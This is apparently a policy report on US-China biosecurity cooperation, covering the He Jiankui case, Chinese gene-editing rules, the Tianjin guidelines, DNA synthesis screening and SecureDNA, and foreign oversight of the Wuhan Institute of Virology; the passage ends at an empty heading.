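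The weakest point was the ethics committees. In Zhang's *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (2019), Zhai Xiaomei, one of the four, said that China had too few and that many were not up to the job. Another expert told China Daily that local hospitals should have no power to approve anything as risky as editing embryos, and that requiring national approval would have prevented the experiment. But He Jiankui was willing to forge one approval and might not have applied for another, though a clinic would have had more reason to check.

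In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine without a licence. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Prosecutors had to use that charge because implanting an edited embryo was not a specific crime in China. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty.

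### The rules since 2018

China has since filled that gap and added several layers of review.

| Rule | What it covers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 (in force 2021) | Medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos | Sets a general duty to obey the law, protect health and respect ethics |
| Criminal Law, Article 336-1 (in force 2021) | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal | Up to three years in prison in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones |
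| Measures for ethical review of research involving people (February 2023) | Life-science and medical research in hospitals, universities and research institutes | The institution's own committee decides, and government departments supervise it |
| Trial measures for science and technology ethics review (in force December 2023) | Research on people and animals, and other work with ethical risks, including some AI | Outside experts must repeat the review for a list of high-risk work, which includes basic research that alters the nuclear DNA of embryos |
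| Ethical guidelines for human genome editing research (July 2024) | Editing in laboratories and in patients | Rule out clinical research on heritable editing for now, and guide committees and scientists on the rest |

The criminal law is the clearest of these rules. The 2015 norm had conditions that an ambitious scientist could claim to have met. When the American bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui in 2018 whether he understood the principles behind the existing guidance, he replied that he had complied with all the criteria. Article 336-1 leaves no room for that claim because it prohibits the implantation outright. The law doesn't ban laboratory work on embryos, and the 2024 guidelines leave open the possibility of heritable editing once it is safe and society broadly accepts it. The Chinese position on principle is therefore still close to the one agreed in Washington.

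Oversight of everything short of implantation depends mostly on the scientist's institution. The policy behind the 2023 measures, translated into English by CSET as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), gives universities, laboratories and other research institutions the main responsibility for ethics review, and the science ministry oversees the system. *“Ethics first” reform for medical research in China* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift from reacting to scandals to preventing them. But a hospital that wants to be first with a treatment has a reason to approve it, and the members of its ethics committee work for the hospital or know people who do. Separate rules govern human genetic data. Chinese scientists have also helped draft the Tianjin guidelines, an international code of conduct for biologists.

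### A death in Shanghai

The reforms failed a serious test in 2025. A six-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development, died a week after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital. The edits weren't heritable, so the ban on implanting edited embryos didn't apply, but the rules on ethical review did.

The city's investigators published their findings in November 2026, and the state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported them in *6岁女童基因编辑后死亡，官方通报处置结果* (2026). The hospital's ethics committee had noticed that evidence on toxicity and safety was missing and asked for it, but approved the trial without receiving it. The laboratory team, led by the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu, failed to promptly pass on a primate safety report that contained warning signs. The consent form mentioned severe complications but didn't stress that the girl could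 die. Her family had paid more than five million yuan towards the research, and members of the team had accepted money and gifts from them.

The team described the treatment in *Nature* in February 2026 without mentioning the death. The public learned of the death in July from *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that reports on scientific misconduct. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026), *Science* found that the hospital had used a provision that requires no approval from national regulators and had paid only a modest fine after the girl died. The city then dismissed Qiu and a colleague, barred both from government research projects for five years and punished several officials, including the head of the ethics committee's office.

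Caixin interpreted the outcome as a sign of stricter regulation, and Shanghai's health authority has begun inspecting similar trials. A national regulation that took effect in May 2026 also requires institutions to file such trials with the central health authority. The penalties came after journalists had exposed the case. A journalist also exposed the 2018 case. Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found He Jiankui's entry in a Chinese clinical trial registry. In both cases, colleagues and committees knew more than the reporters did but said nothing publicly.

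### One man or a permissive system?

Chinese officials have treated the 2018 births as the work of a man who defied the rules for fame. Good evidence supports this view. He Jiankui concealed the trial at conferences where he discussed its risks, he appears to have relied on a forged approval, and Chinese scientists condemned him within hours. Even reformers such as Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019), in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, describe him as an outlier whom better regulation should restrain.

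The other explanation is that people around He Jiankui made the experiment easy. Shenzhen reportedly gave him $6 million to start his company, and a national talent programme had just chosen him. The chairman of the hospital's ethics committee had once been a director of that company, which matters if any of the signatures were genuine. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had discussed with "Mayor Xie" when to announce the births. Two people close to He Jiankui identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who didn't answer *Science*'s questions. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, concluded from China's surveillance powers that the government must have known everything, but that is a guess. Even if a local official knew, that would not prove that Beijing approved.

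Foreigners were part of the permissive system too. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian at Arizona State University and William Hurlbut's son, argues that the American academies' 2017 report did not set a clear enough limit, and that calling He Jiankui a rogue lets scientific leaders avoid examining their own part. Richard Hynes, who co-wrote the report, replies that He Jiankui ignored its strict criteria. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Hynes and Charo are probably right that different wording would not have changed his mind, but it might have led the people he told to act, because someone who hears about a clear violation has less reason to wait.

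The evidence points more to a permissive system than to an isolated violation, although the norm itself was widely shared. He Jiankui deceived some people, but many others knew enough to be worried, and no one had both the duty and the power to intervene. Technical difficulty wasn't what held other scientists back, either. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely said in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists" could have done the experiment.

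This happens outside China too. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, created a baby with DNA from three people and did the work in Mexico because American rules didn't allow it. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment, and the lead scientist had a financial stake in the field. The Shanghai investigators found some of the same faults 27 years later. In 2017, He Jiankui showed colleagues a slide about Gelsinger to warn them that one failure could destroy their field.

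### Embryo editing since the scandal

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon announced a new laboratory in Beijing for gene therapies, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024, he said that Chinese and American companies were funding him, but refused to name them. He also said he had turned down offers to repeat the experiment in countries with lax rules, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024). By 2025, he was promoting a plan to prevent Alzheimer's disease by editing embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, reports that he has since admitted he has no laboratory in Beijing.

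The Chinese government has taken He Jiankui's passport but hasn't silenced him. In *The outcast gene-editor*, Higgins found him living in a government-backed research district north of Beijing and insisting that China was ready to embrace him. Supporters of the permissive-system explanation can cite this tolerance, but the government has not let him resume clinical work, which is a better measure of whether it takes the ban seriously.

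The summits continued without changing the basic rule. He Jiankui presented his work at the 2018 meeting in Hong Kong, whose organisers condemned it but declined to call for a ban. A third summit, held in London in 2023 and no longer co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

The most open pressure on the norm now comes from the United States. Federal rules make it illegal to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, mainly because Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. Congress must renew that bar every year, and some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax the restrictions. Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from backers including the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong, according to Fortune (2025). Reporters heard that its executives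 had privately identified a couple interested in taking part. KQED reports that the founder, Lucas Harrington, told them this was inaccurate and that the company would do enough laboratory research first.

Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's former romantic partner, announced a company in 2025 that aimed to create gene-edited babies openly. She replaced it with Origin Genomics in March 2026, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

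The technique has improved too. In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported correcting harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with base editing, which swaps single DNA letters without cutting both strands. Dattaro notes in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* (2026) that the team did not intend the embryos for pregnancies. Better editing weakens the safety objection, so the summit's other condition, broad agreement in society, matters more. No country can meet that condition for the rest of the world. A Chinese scientist who hears of an American company's secret plans today would have as little idea whom to tell as Porteus had in 2018.

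## What has cooperation on biosecurity produced?

Chinese and foreign biologists have produced a voluntary code of conduct, a joint call for compulsory checks on orders of custom DNA, and software that can do those checks. China has not yet adopted a binding rule as a result. The US government adopted one in November 2026 for laboratories with federal funding, but President Trump had ordered work on it nine months before the joint call, so the call can't have prompted it.

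### The Tianjin guidelines

The code of conduct began as a Chinese proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its members agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct could make scientists more aware of the danger. At the treaty's 2016 review conference, China and Pakistan proposed a model code written by scholars at Tianjin University, and they submitted a follow-up document in 2018.

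In July 2019, Tianjin's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, held a one-day meeting in Washington. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019), more than 100 people came. Officials from the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department both said that international cooperation was falling short. Sun Youhai, the dean of Tianjin's law school, said that He Jiankui's experiment had subverted Chinese regulations, and he called for stronger enforcement. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins asked whether countries had any right to know when another was doing research that could let a deadly pathogen spread out of control, but the published account records no answer.

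Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, sponsored the project, and the organisers acknowledged this in print. Two years later, the Chinese government was promoting the partners' guidelines at the United Nations. Chinese officials can evidently tolerate an American funder in a background role when the recipients disclose the money and the idea came from China. However, the meeting took place before the pandemic, when biology was a less sensitive subject between the two governments.

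In 2021, the two universities worked with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of scientific academies, to turn the model code into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. About 20 experts commented on drafts at two online workshops. The project was private but, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the organisers stayed in close touch with the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

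The ten principles cover ethical standards, law, responsible research, respect for research participants, management of research, education, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Most describe good habits. Scientists should think about misuse at every stage of a project and receive regular ethics training. Institutions should set up oversight, and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the risks. The full text of the guidelines is in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021), which China's ambassador sent to the UN Secretary-General. The guidelines ban no specific experiment and set no penalties. They also don't specify where scientists should report a colleague's dangerous plans, which the people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment most needed to know.

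Such general wording made agreement easier. Scientists from 21 countries took part in the discussions, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the resulting guidelines in July 2021. The Partnership has more than 140 member academies (InterAcademy Partnership, *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*). China and Pakistan then asked the next review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines too, and to have countries share their experience of spreading them (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct*, 2021). The conference met in late 2022 and did not endorse them.

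China also had diplomatic reasons to promote the guidelines. Wang, of the South China Morning Post, reported that China was seeking a larger role in global biosecurity while it argued with the United States over the origins of Covid-19. American scientists helped to write the guidelines, which are no worse even if they let Beijing look responsible while giving up almost nothing.

The more serious objection is that voluntary codes change little. Nobody appears to have counted how many laboratories use the guidelines. The best-documented user is Tianjin University, which based biosecurity training for its own researchers on them. Yang Xue's presentation on that training, *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers*, acknowledges that life scientists still lack awareness of the risks of their research and that empirical evidence is lacking. *Key issues in the implementation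 of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Shang, Mprah and colleagues, 2022) surveyed projects that teach scientists about biosecurity. According to London Metropolitan University's *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists*, it concluded that codes without effective teaching would leave attitudes "largely unchanged". Even good teaching has limits, since He Jiankui knew the norm before he broke it.

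### The NTI dialogue

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Beijing organisation of arms control specialists, run a Track 2 dialogue on biosecurity. After an exchange in 2024, American and Chinese experts met online in January 2025. According to NTI, they discussed oversight of dual-use research, good practice in checking DNA orders, AI use in biology, and training for young specialists. In November 2025, experts from universities, companies and non-governmental groups met in person in Beijing.

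The two organisations published the results three months later in NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). They asked the international community to:

- treat the prevention of misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists, as a shared priority;
- assess new biological risks jointly, including those that arise when people use AI in the life sciences;
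- invest in technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology;
- pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's laws;
- support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research;
- develop national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life;
- keep training young specialists through exchanges, workshops and dialogues.

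NTI and CACDA wrote that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Nobody has made such an organism, but some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise one. Unlike the norm on heritable genome editing, the norm against mirror life has no conditions. It was probably easier to agree on because no laboratory has to give up a product or a nearly finished experiment.

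The request on screening has changed the most. In January 2025, the experts talked about spreading good practice, and a year later the organisers wanted screening to be compulsory. But only the two co-chairs signed, so it isn't clear how many of the Chinese participants agreed with every item. The AI scientists who met in London that April also asked for compulsory screening, so two separate groups with Chinese members have now done so.

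None of the seven requests covers either government's military research, so they do not help settle the dispute over whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### How screening works

Biologists who need a gene usually order it from a specialist company. They send the sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA and RNA. The price per nucleotide has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, so many more people can afford to order.

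In synthesis screening, the company checks what the customer has ordered and who the customer is. Suppose a university laboratory orders the gene for a fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow under a microscope. The company confirms that the customer is a real person who works at the university. Its software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and finds no match. The company makes the gene, ships it and keeps a record.

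Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from the Ebola virus. The company's screening software finds that the best match is unique to a controlled pathogen, so the company holds the order. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes a follow-up review in which an employee asks what the researcher wants the gene for and whether the laboratory has the authority to work with it. The employee may also look up the researcher's publications or contact the university. If the answers make sense, the company ships the gene. Otherwise it refuses and may report the order to the authorities.

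Comparing sequences is now cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because a person has to read about them. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from an American think tank, cites a study in which AI cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the cheaper check would add little to the price.

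Chinese and foreign scientists have also built SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA synthesis, which is run by a Swiss foundation. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) tested it on 67 million nucleotides of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The team included Andrew Yao, researchers at the Chinese genomics company BGI, and Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method.

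The system addresses a problem of trust. A customer's order may be a trade secret, so a Chinese supplier won't want to send it to a foreign database. The database must be secret too, because it shows what the screeners are looking for. SecureDNA therefore compares orders with the database in scrambled form:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It scrambles each piece with the help of several servers, each of which holds only part of a secret key. The servers never see the sequence.
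3. The database, which holds dangerous pieces scrambled with the same key, reports whether any of them match.
4. If one does and the customer has no authorisation, the supplier refuses the order.

The database contains pieces of controlled sequences and predicted working variants of them. It excludes any piece that also occurs in harmless sequences, which is meant to prevent false alarms so that people don't have to review ambiguous matches.

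SecureDNA labels each controlled piece of DNA with the regions that regulate it, so China and the United States could use the same system with different lists. The supplier also gets a signed, dated record of each check, which it could show to a regulator. Baum and colleagues accept that software alone can't stop a supplier that chooses to make dangerous DNA. SecureDNA is still the most practical product of this cooperation, because a company can use it without joining a dialogue or agreeing on policy.

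### Chinese suppliers

China has more DNA suppliers than any other country, with about 34% of the world's total according to ChinaTalk. IFP similarly estimates that China has 33% of roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. These figures count companies, not the amount of DNA they sell. In the webinar presentation *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, Weiwen Zhang (2025) valued the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the world total of 7.16 billion. Many Chinese suppliers must therefore be small, and small companies are the least able to pay for careful checks.

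Zhang directs Tianjin's biosafety centre. The presentation summarised a survey of the Chinese industry that ended in March 2025. DNA suppliers used different software and different thresholds, with some screening orders from 50 nucleotides upwards and others only from 200. Some updated their databases only once a year. Screening didn't happen in real time, although suppliers typically make the DNA within a day. Companies had too little access to expert judgement and relied too much on the customer's identity when deciding whether to accept an order.

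The survey also found that suppliers applied high standards to international orders and low ones to domestic orders. They can evidently screen more carefully when foreign customers or export rules require it. A pathogen made from a domestic order could spread abroad, so foreigners have a direct interest in the domestic checks, even though they have the least influence over them.

Suppliers told the researchers that they made very little profit and worried about the cost of a mandate. ChinaTalk replies that a mandate would help careful companies, because competitors that skip the checks can currently undercut them. It also suggests that China could find customer checks easier than other countries, since the state already verifies most people's identities. The Tianjin survey casts some doubt on that advantage, because a supplier may know who a customer is and still be unable to judge whether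 the order makes sense.

Some large Chinese suppliers already screen voluntarily. In 2017, a BGI company joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check orders and customers. GenScript is also a member. Companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. But the consortium depends on fees and goodwill, and it can't penalise members that screen badly or make other companies join. IFP reports that several independent tests found screening across the industry inadequate.

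IFP's model of how much screening reduces risk helps show why China matters. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, may meet a supplier that screens, and may try again after a refusal. Screening achieved little when few suppliers did it, but the benefits rose quickly once more than 50–60% did, partly because an attacker could no longer count on finding one that didn't. Mandates in the United States and the European Union would cover only about 36% of suppliers of gene-length DNA, and adding China would raise that to about 70%. The real gap is smaller, because some companies outside those places already screen. The model's creators work for a funder of biosecurity projects and chose many of the assumptions themselves, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the general pattern.

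### The law on screening

Neither China nor the United States yet requires every DNA supplier to screen, but the United States has gone further. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy replaced a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened.

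| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National rule | Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers; full force in October 2027 | No national screening mandate |
| Shortest order that suppliers must check | 50 nucleotides | None set; companies choose their own threshold |
| Oversight of screening | A federal standards agency, NIST, tests suppliers and their software | No dedicated national testing scheme |
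| Reporting | Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI | Companies' practices vary |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to federal grants | None specific to screening |
| Possible next step | Two bills in Congress that would cover private customers too | A rule under the Biosecurity Law |

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires government departments to monitor the acquisition and transfer of organisms, equipment and technology that terrorists could use. ChinaTalk thinks officials could interpret this as a basis for gene synthesis screening, and some Chinese scholars want officials to regulate screening. *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), published in a Chinese journal, argues that fixed lists of dangerous organisms can't keep up with new genes that fit no existing category,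 and that screening could supplement and gradually replace a system based only on lists. It openly traces the idea to the United States. Weiwen Zhang, its third author, helped lead the 2019 meeting in Washington, so years of exchange have at least supported a Chinese expert who now argues for screening in China.

American law may also influence Chinese companies directly. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. This has already happened in Germany, where IFP spoke to a supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A Chinese supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will face the same incentive. The survey from Tianjin suggests that such a company might improve its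 checks on exports but not on domestic orders. Only a Chinese rule would reliably change how it checks domestic orders.

Both countries' systems have gaps. Short sequences are harder to judge than whole genes, companies seldom see one another's records, and many laboratories already own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site. The American policy covers new machines but doesn't require owners to replace old ones. A determined person might also modify an existing organism without ordering much DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins therefore regards screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

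Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and in one trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 gave little help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. Sceptics could reasonably ask whether mandatory screening is urgent. The case for acting early is that screening costs little compared with a pandemic. IFP cites a British estimate that every pound spent on mandatory screening would save £3.50, mainly by making pandemics less likely. That estimate depends on how often such attacks would otherwise happen, which nobody knows.

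### Demonstrated and contingent cooperation

Screening is a good example of demonstrated cooperation, in which each side takes a safety step it wants anyway and shows that it has done so. In contingent cooperation, a step makes sense only if the other side also complies. Arms control is usually contingent, because a country that gives up weapons while its rival secretly keeps them ends up weaker. ChinaTalk applies this distinction to screening and points out that an American mandate makes Americans safer even if China does nothing, and a Chinese mandate does the same for people in China.

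Each government could therefore start with its own suppliers. ChinaTalk proposes a shared minimum standard for which orders to check and what to ask customers. The two governments could then publish how many orders their suppliers screen, how much of the market this covers and how many orders go to a human reviewer. Neither side would have to inspect the other's companies or reveal a customer's name.

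The share of companies that screen is easy to report, but many tiny suppliers can distort it. The share of orders screened is more informative, but companies dislike disclosing it. IFP also sees a security risk in publishing a list of the companies that screen, because it would reveal which ones don't. National totals would give the other government useful evidence without creating such a list.

The American policy of November 2026 is a public step of this kind. Within a week, an article by 王 in a Chinese science newspaper had described it in detail, including American experts' complaints about its narrow scope and uncertain funding. Chinese officials can learn what Washington has done, and how incomplete it is, without a private briefing. A future president could revise the policy, so an act of Congress would be more convincing evidence of American commitment.

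Some useful measures would depend on cooperation. For example, governments or companies would have to share records to recognise a suspicious pattern across suppliers in several countries. Each side would worry about exposing trade secrets or helping the other's intelligence services. SecureDNA could reduce this problem by comparing scrambled records, but only if most suppliers used it. ChinaTalk expects repeated domestic steps to build the trust needed for such measures. The AI talks offer little support for this so far, since they have depended mostly on summits. Domestic screening would still be worth having even if that trust never developed.

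Christine Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, has linked the case for mandatory screening to the talks that followed President Trump's visit to Beijing, and ChinaTalk has called for the talks to cover the subject. The US and Chinese governments have not announced an agreement on it.

### Incident reporting and the treaty dispute

Sharing information about dangerous orders would be much harder than publishing totals, because a government would have to admit that someone in its country had tried to obtain dangerous material. ChinaTalk argues that Beijing is especially reluctant to report biosecurity failures, and proposes that each country handle its own suspicious customers privately at first. China's record supports this caution. Officials kept quiet about the girl's death in the Shanghai gene-editing trial until journalists exposed it, and foreign governments still complain about missing information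 from the Wuhan laboratories. Private handling would avoid embarrassment but would leave the other country without a warning it might need.

ChinaTalk also advises against taking screening to the World Health Organization or the Biological Weapons Convention, where it could become part of older disputes about inspection and cheating. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith considers the lack of a system for verifying compliance one of the convention's main weaknesses, but still wants the United States to seek common screening standards with China in good faith.

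The longest-running dispute is about China's own conduct. In April 2022, the US State Department reported that China had run a biological weapons programme from the 1950s to the late 1980s, although it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The department said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated the programme. It also raised concerns about research by military medical institutes on toxins with both civilian and military uses. *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology* (2022), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says Beijing postponed a meeting with the United States on the treaty in 2021 and cancelled another in early 2022. Scientists' work on the Tianjin guidelines nevertheless went ahead in 2021.

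China rejects the accusation, saying that it has never developed biological weapons and fully observes the treaty. Sun told the Washington meeting in 2019 that China had written the treaty into national law. Chinese diplomats also have a strong reply to the complaint about missing information, which is that the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001 that would have introduced inspections, and China has repeatedly called for negotiations to resume.

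The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. An old programme may have ended even if nobody has proved that it did, and research on toxins can serve defence as well as attack. The State Department keeps some of its evidence classified, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. On the other side, a national law and a diplomatic denial don't show what happens inside a military laboratory.

The dispute weakens the case for some kinds of cooperation more than others. Screening targets individuals and small groups, because a government can make whatever DNA it wants in its own laboratories. An American who helps a Chinese supplier check its customers therefore does very little to help a military programme, even if one exists. Detailed discussion of what makes a particular pathogen more dangerous could help such a programme much more.

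## What control did foreign partners have over the Wuhan laboratories?

Foreign partners had very little control over the Wuhan Institute of Virology, even though France helped design its most secure laboratory and the United States paid for some of its research. Both governments had written rights to oversee work there, but no way to enforce them once the Chinese side stopped cooperating. The American funding agency had also neglected basic checks while relations were still good. Foreign partners had more control over things they could withhold, such as training and virus samples.

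### The French-designed laboratory

A biosafety level 4 laboratory has the strictest containment. Scientists in sealed suits use it to study viruses such as Ebola, which kill many of the people they infect. China had no such laboratory when SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread there in 2003. The next year, France agreed to help build one in Wuhan. *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, an investigation by Laske and Massey for the French news site Mediapart, gives the most detailed account of what followed. It relies partly on unnamed officials.

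The building is a copy of a laboratory in Lyon, designed by the same architects. A Chinese firm did the main construction, and a French firm installed the containment systems. Between 2009 and 2016, nine Chinese staff each trained for three weeks inside the Lyon laboratory.

In return, China promised to strengthen its laws on possessing and moving dangerous pathogens, using French law as a source. The safeguards included an inventory of virus strains, open to inspection. The two governments also planned to run much of the research together.

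| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| A joint committee would help to choose research programmes, monitor them and review them every year | It last met in June 2016, eight months before the laboratory opened |
| About 50 French scientists would take part, with €1 million over five years | None had taken up a post by May 2020 |
| China would bring its biosafety standards into line with international ones | French officials worked on the texts but had no penalty to apply if China didn't comply |
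| The head of the Lyon laboratory would join a scientific council in Wuhan | He accepted, but as far as he knows the council never met |

The Chinese regulator alone certified the laboratory, and the French prime minister inaugurated it in February 2017. From then on, nobody in Wuhan needed French approval for anything. Hervé Raoul, the head of the Lyon laboratory, visited the Wuhan laboratory several times but never saw it in operation.

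French defence and intelligence officials had warned for years that China might copy the laboratory for its army and that France might be unable to check what went on inside. One senior civil servant told Laske and Massey that most experts had concluded "we couldn't monitor anything at all". Another remembered asking the managers what France would do if China broke the terms, and they admitted that they had no answer.

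The project survived because SARS had given it a good medical purpose and because Alain Mérieux, a billionaire from a Lyon family of vaccine and diagnostics makers, pushed hard for it. He became co-chair of the joint committee in 2008 and blamed French incompetence for many of the delays. He complained that the French standards body had submitted an incomplete proposal and that French officials still hadn't finished analysing China's biosafety documents. A French foreign ministry official largely agreed with him in 2010. France therefore made poor use of the years when China still needed its help. Language was also an obstacle. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against malicious acts, and a civil servant who worked on the standards said that the Chinese side made no distinction between the two.

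It isn't clear who ended the partnership. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, said China might have shut the French out, but France might also have handled the matter badly or lost interest. Some French involvement continued. China Services Info reports that an international expert had worked on quality control and biosafety at the laboratory since 2017 under the French agreement. Such an adviser can improve procedures, but would see much less of the research than 50 scientists working in the building. In November 2017, the Institut Pasteur and two partners agreed to fund a research group connected with the laboratory, at €150,000 a year, but they based it in Shanghai.

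Even those 50 might have missed the research that people later cared about most, because the institute studied coronaviruses in a lower-containment laboratory connected by a walkway to the French-designed one.

### The American grant

In May 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan institute (Brainard, 2023, *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*). The main official account is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

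NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute. Under federal rules, the agency monitors the organisation it pays, and that organisation monitors its own partners. Some other American money passed through two organisations before reaching Wuhan. GAO, Congress's auditor, traced funds from the US Agency for International Development to a Californian university, then to EcoHealth, and then to Wuhan.

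On paper, NIH had several ways to find out what was happening. EcoHealth had to send a progress report every year and report certain results immediately. In 2016, NIH asked whether EcoHealth's project included research that might make some viruses more dangerous, for which the government had paused funding. EcoHealth said the viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIH if any altered virus grew unexpectedly well. NIH accepted this, and from 2018 the grant required immediate notice if a virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain.

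EcoHealth's contracts also allowed it to audit the institute's records. NIH had its own right to see them, as Lauer (2021), a senior NIH official, reminded EcoHealth in a letter.

The reporting failed in the United States before anyone in China had refused anything. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of research was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it in NIH's online system that July but didn't submit it until August 2021. Under NIH's rules, staff had to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but they took almost two years. EcoHealth said it had trouble with the online system, but the auditors found no evidence of this.

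When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that a virus had grown enough to require immediate notice. EcoHealth disagreed, saying it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors, who didn't judge the science, found that NIH had never clearly explained what "immediate" meant. NIH says it doesn't believe the research was connected to the virus that causes Covid-19.

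If EcoHealth had sent the report on time, NIH could have read it before the outbreak, while the institute was still cooperating. EcoHealth's staff could easily have asked follow-up questions, because they met people from the institute at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year.

NIH didn't ask for the original records until November 2021, when it told EcoHealth to obtain copies of the laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind the reports on the fourth and fifth years. EcoHealth asked the institute, which didn't supply them, and NIH officials accepted that they might never see them. EcoHealth had applied an overhead rate of 11% instead of 8% to the Wuhan subaward, NIH told it in a letter. NIH could work this out from paperwork in America, but it couldn't find out what the notebooks contained.

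By then NIH had also stopped the payments, so it could no longer threaten to stop them. In April 2020, it told EcoHealth to send the institute no more money, and five days later it cancelled the whole grant. The auditors found the cancellation improper because NIH gave no valid reason and no information about how to appeal. In July 2020, NIH reinstated the grant but immediately suspended it, and asked for an outside team to inspect the Wuhan institute. It permanently ended the institute's share of the grant in August 2022.

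The US government then blocked the institute from further funding, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. A formal ten-year ban followed in September 2023, and in January 2025 the health department banned EcoHealth for five years. These penalties protect American taxpayers from paying for research their government can't check, but they did not lead to the notebooks being handed over. The government has since restricted foreign research funding more widely.

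An earlier threat to stop paying might not have worked either. The institute received roughly $100,000 a year, very little for what EcoHealth called China's premier institute for virology. Once the pandemic became a dispute between governments, the institute probably had much more to fear from Beijing than from NIH.

### The American office in Beijing

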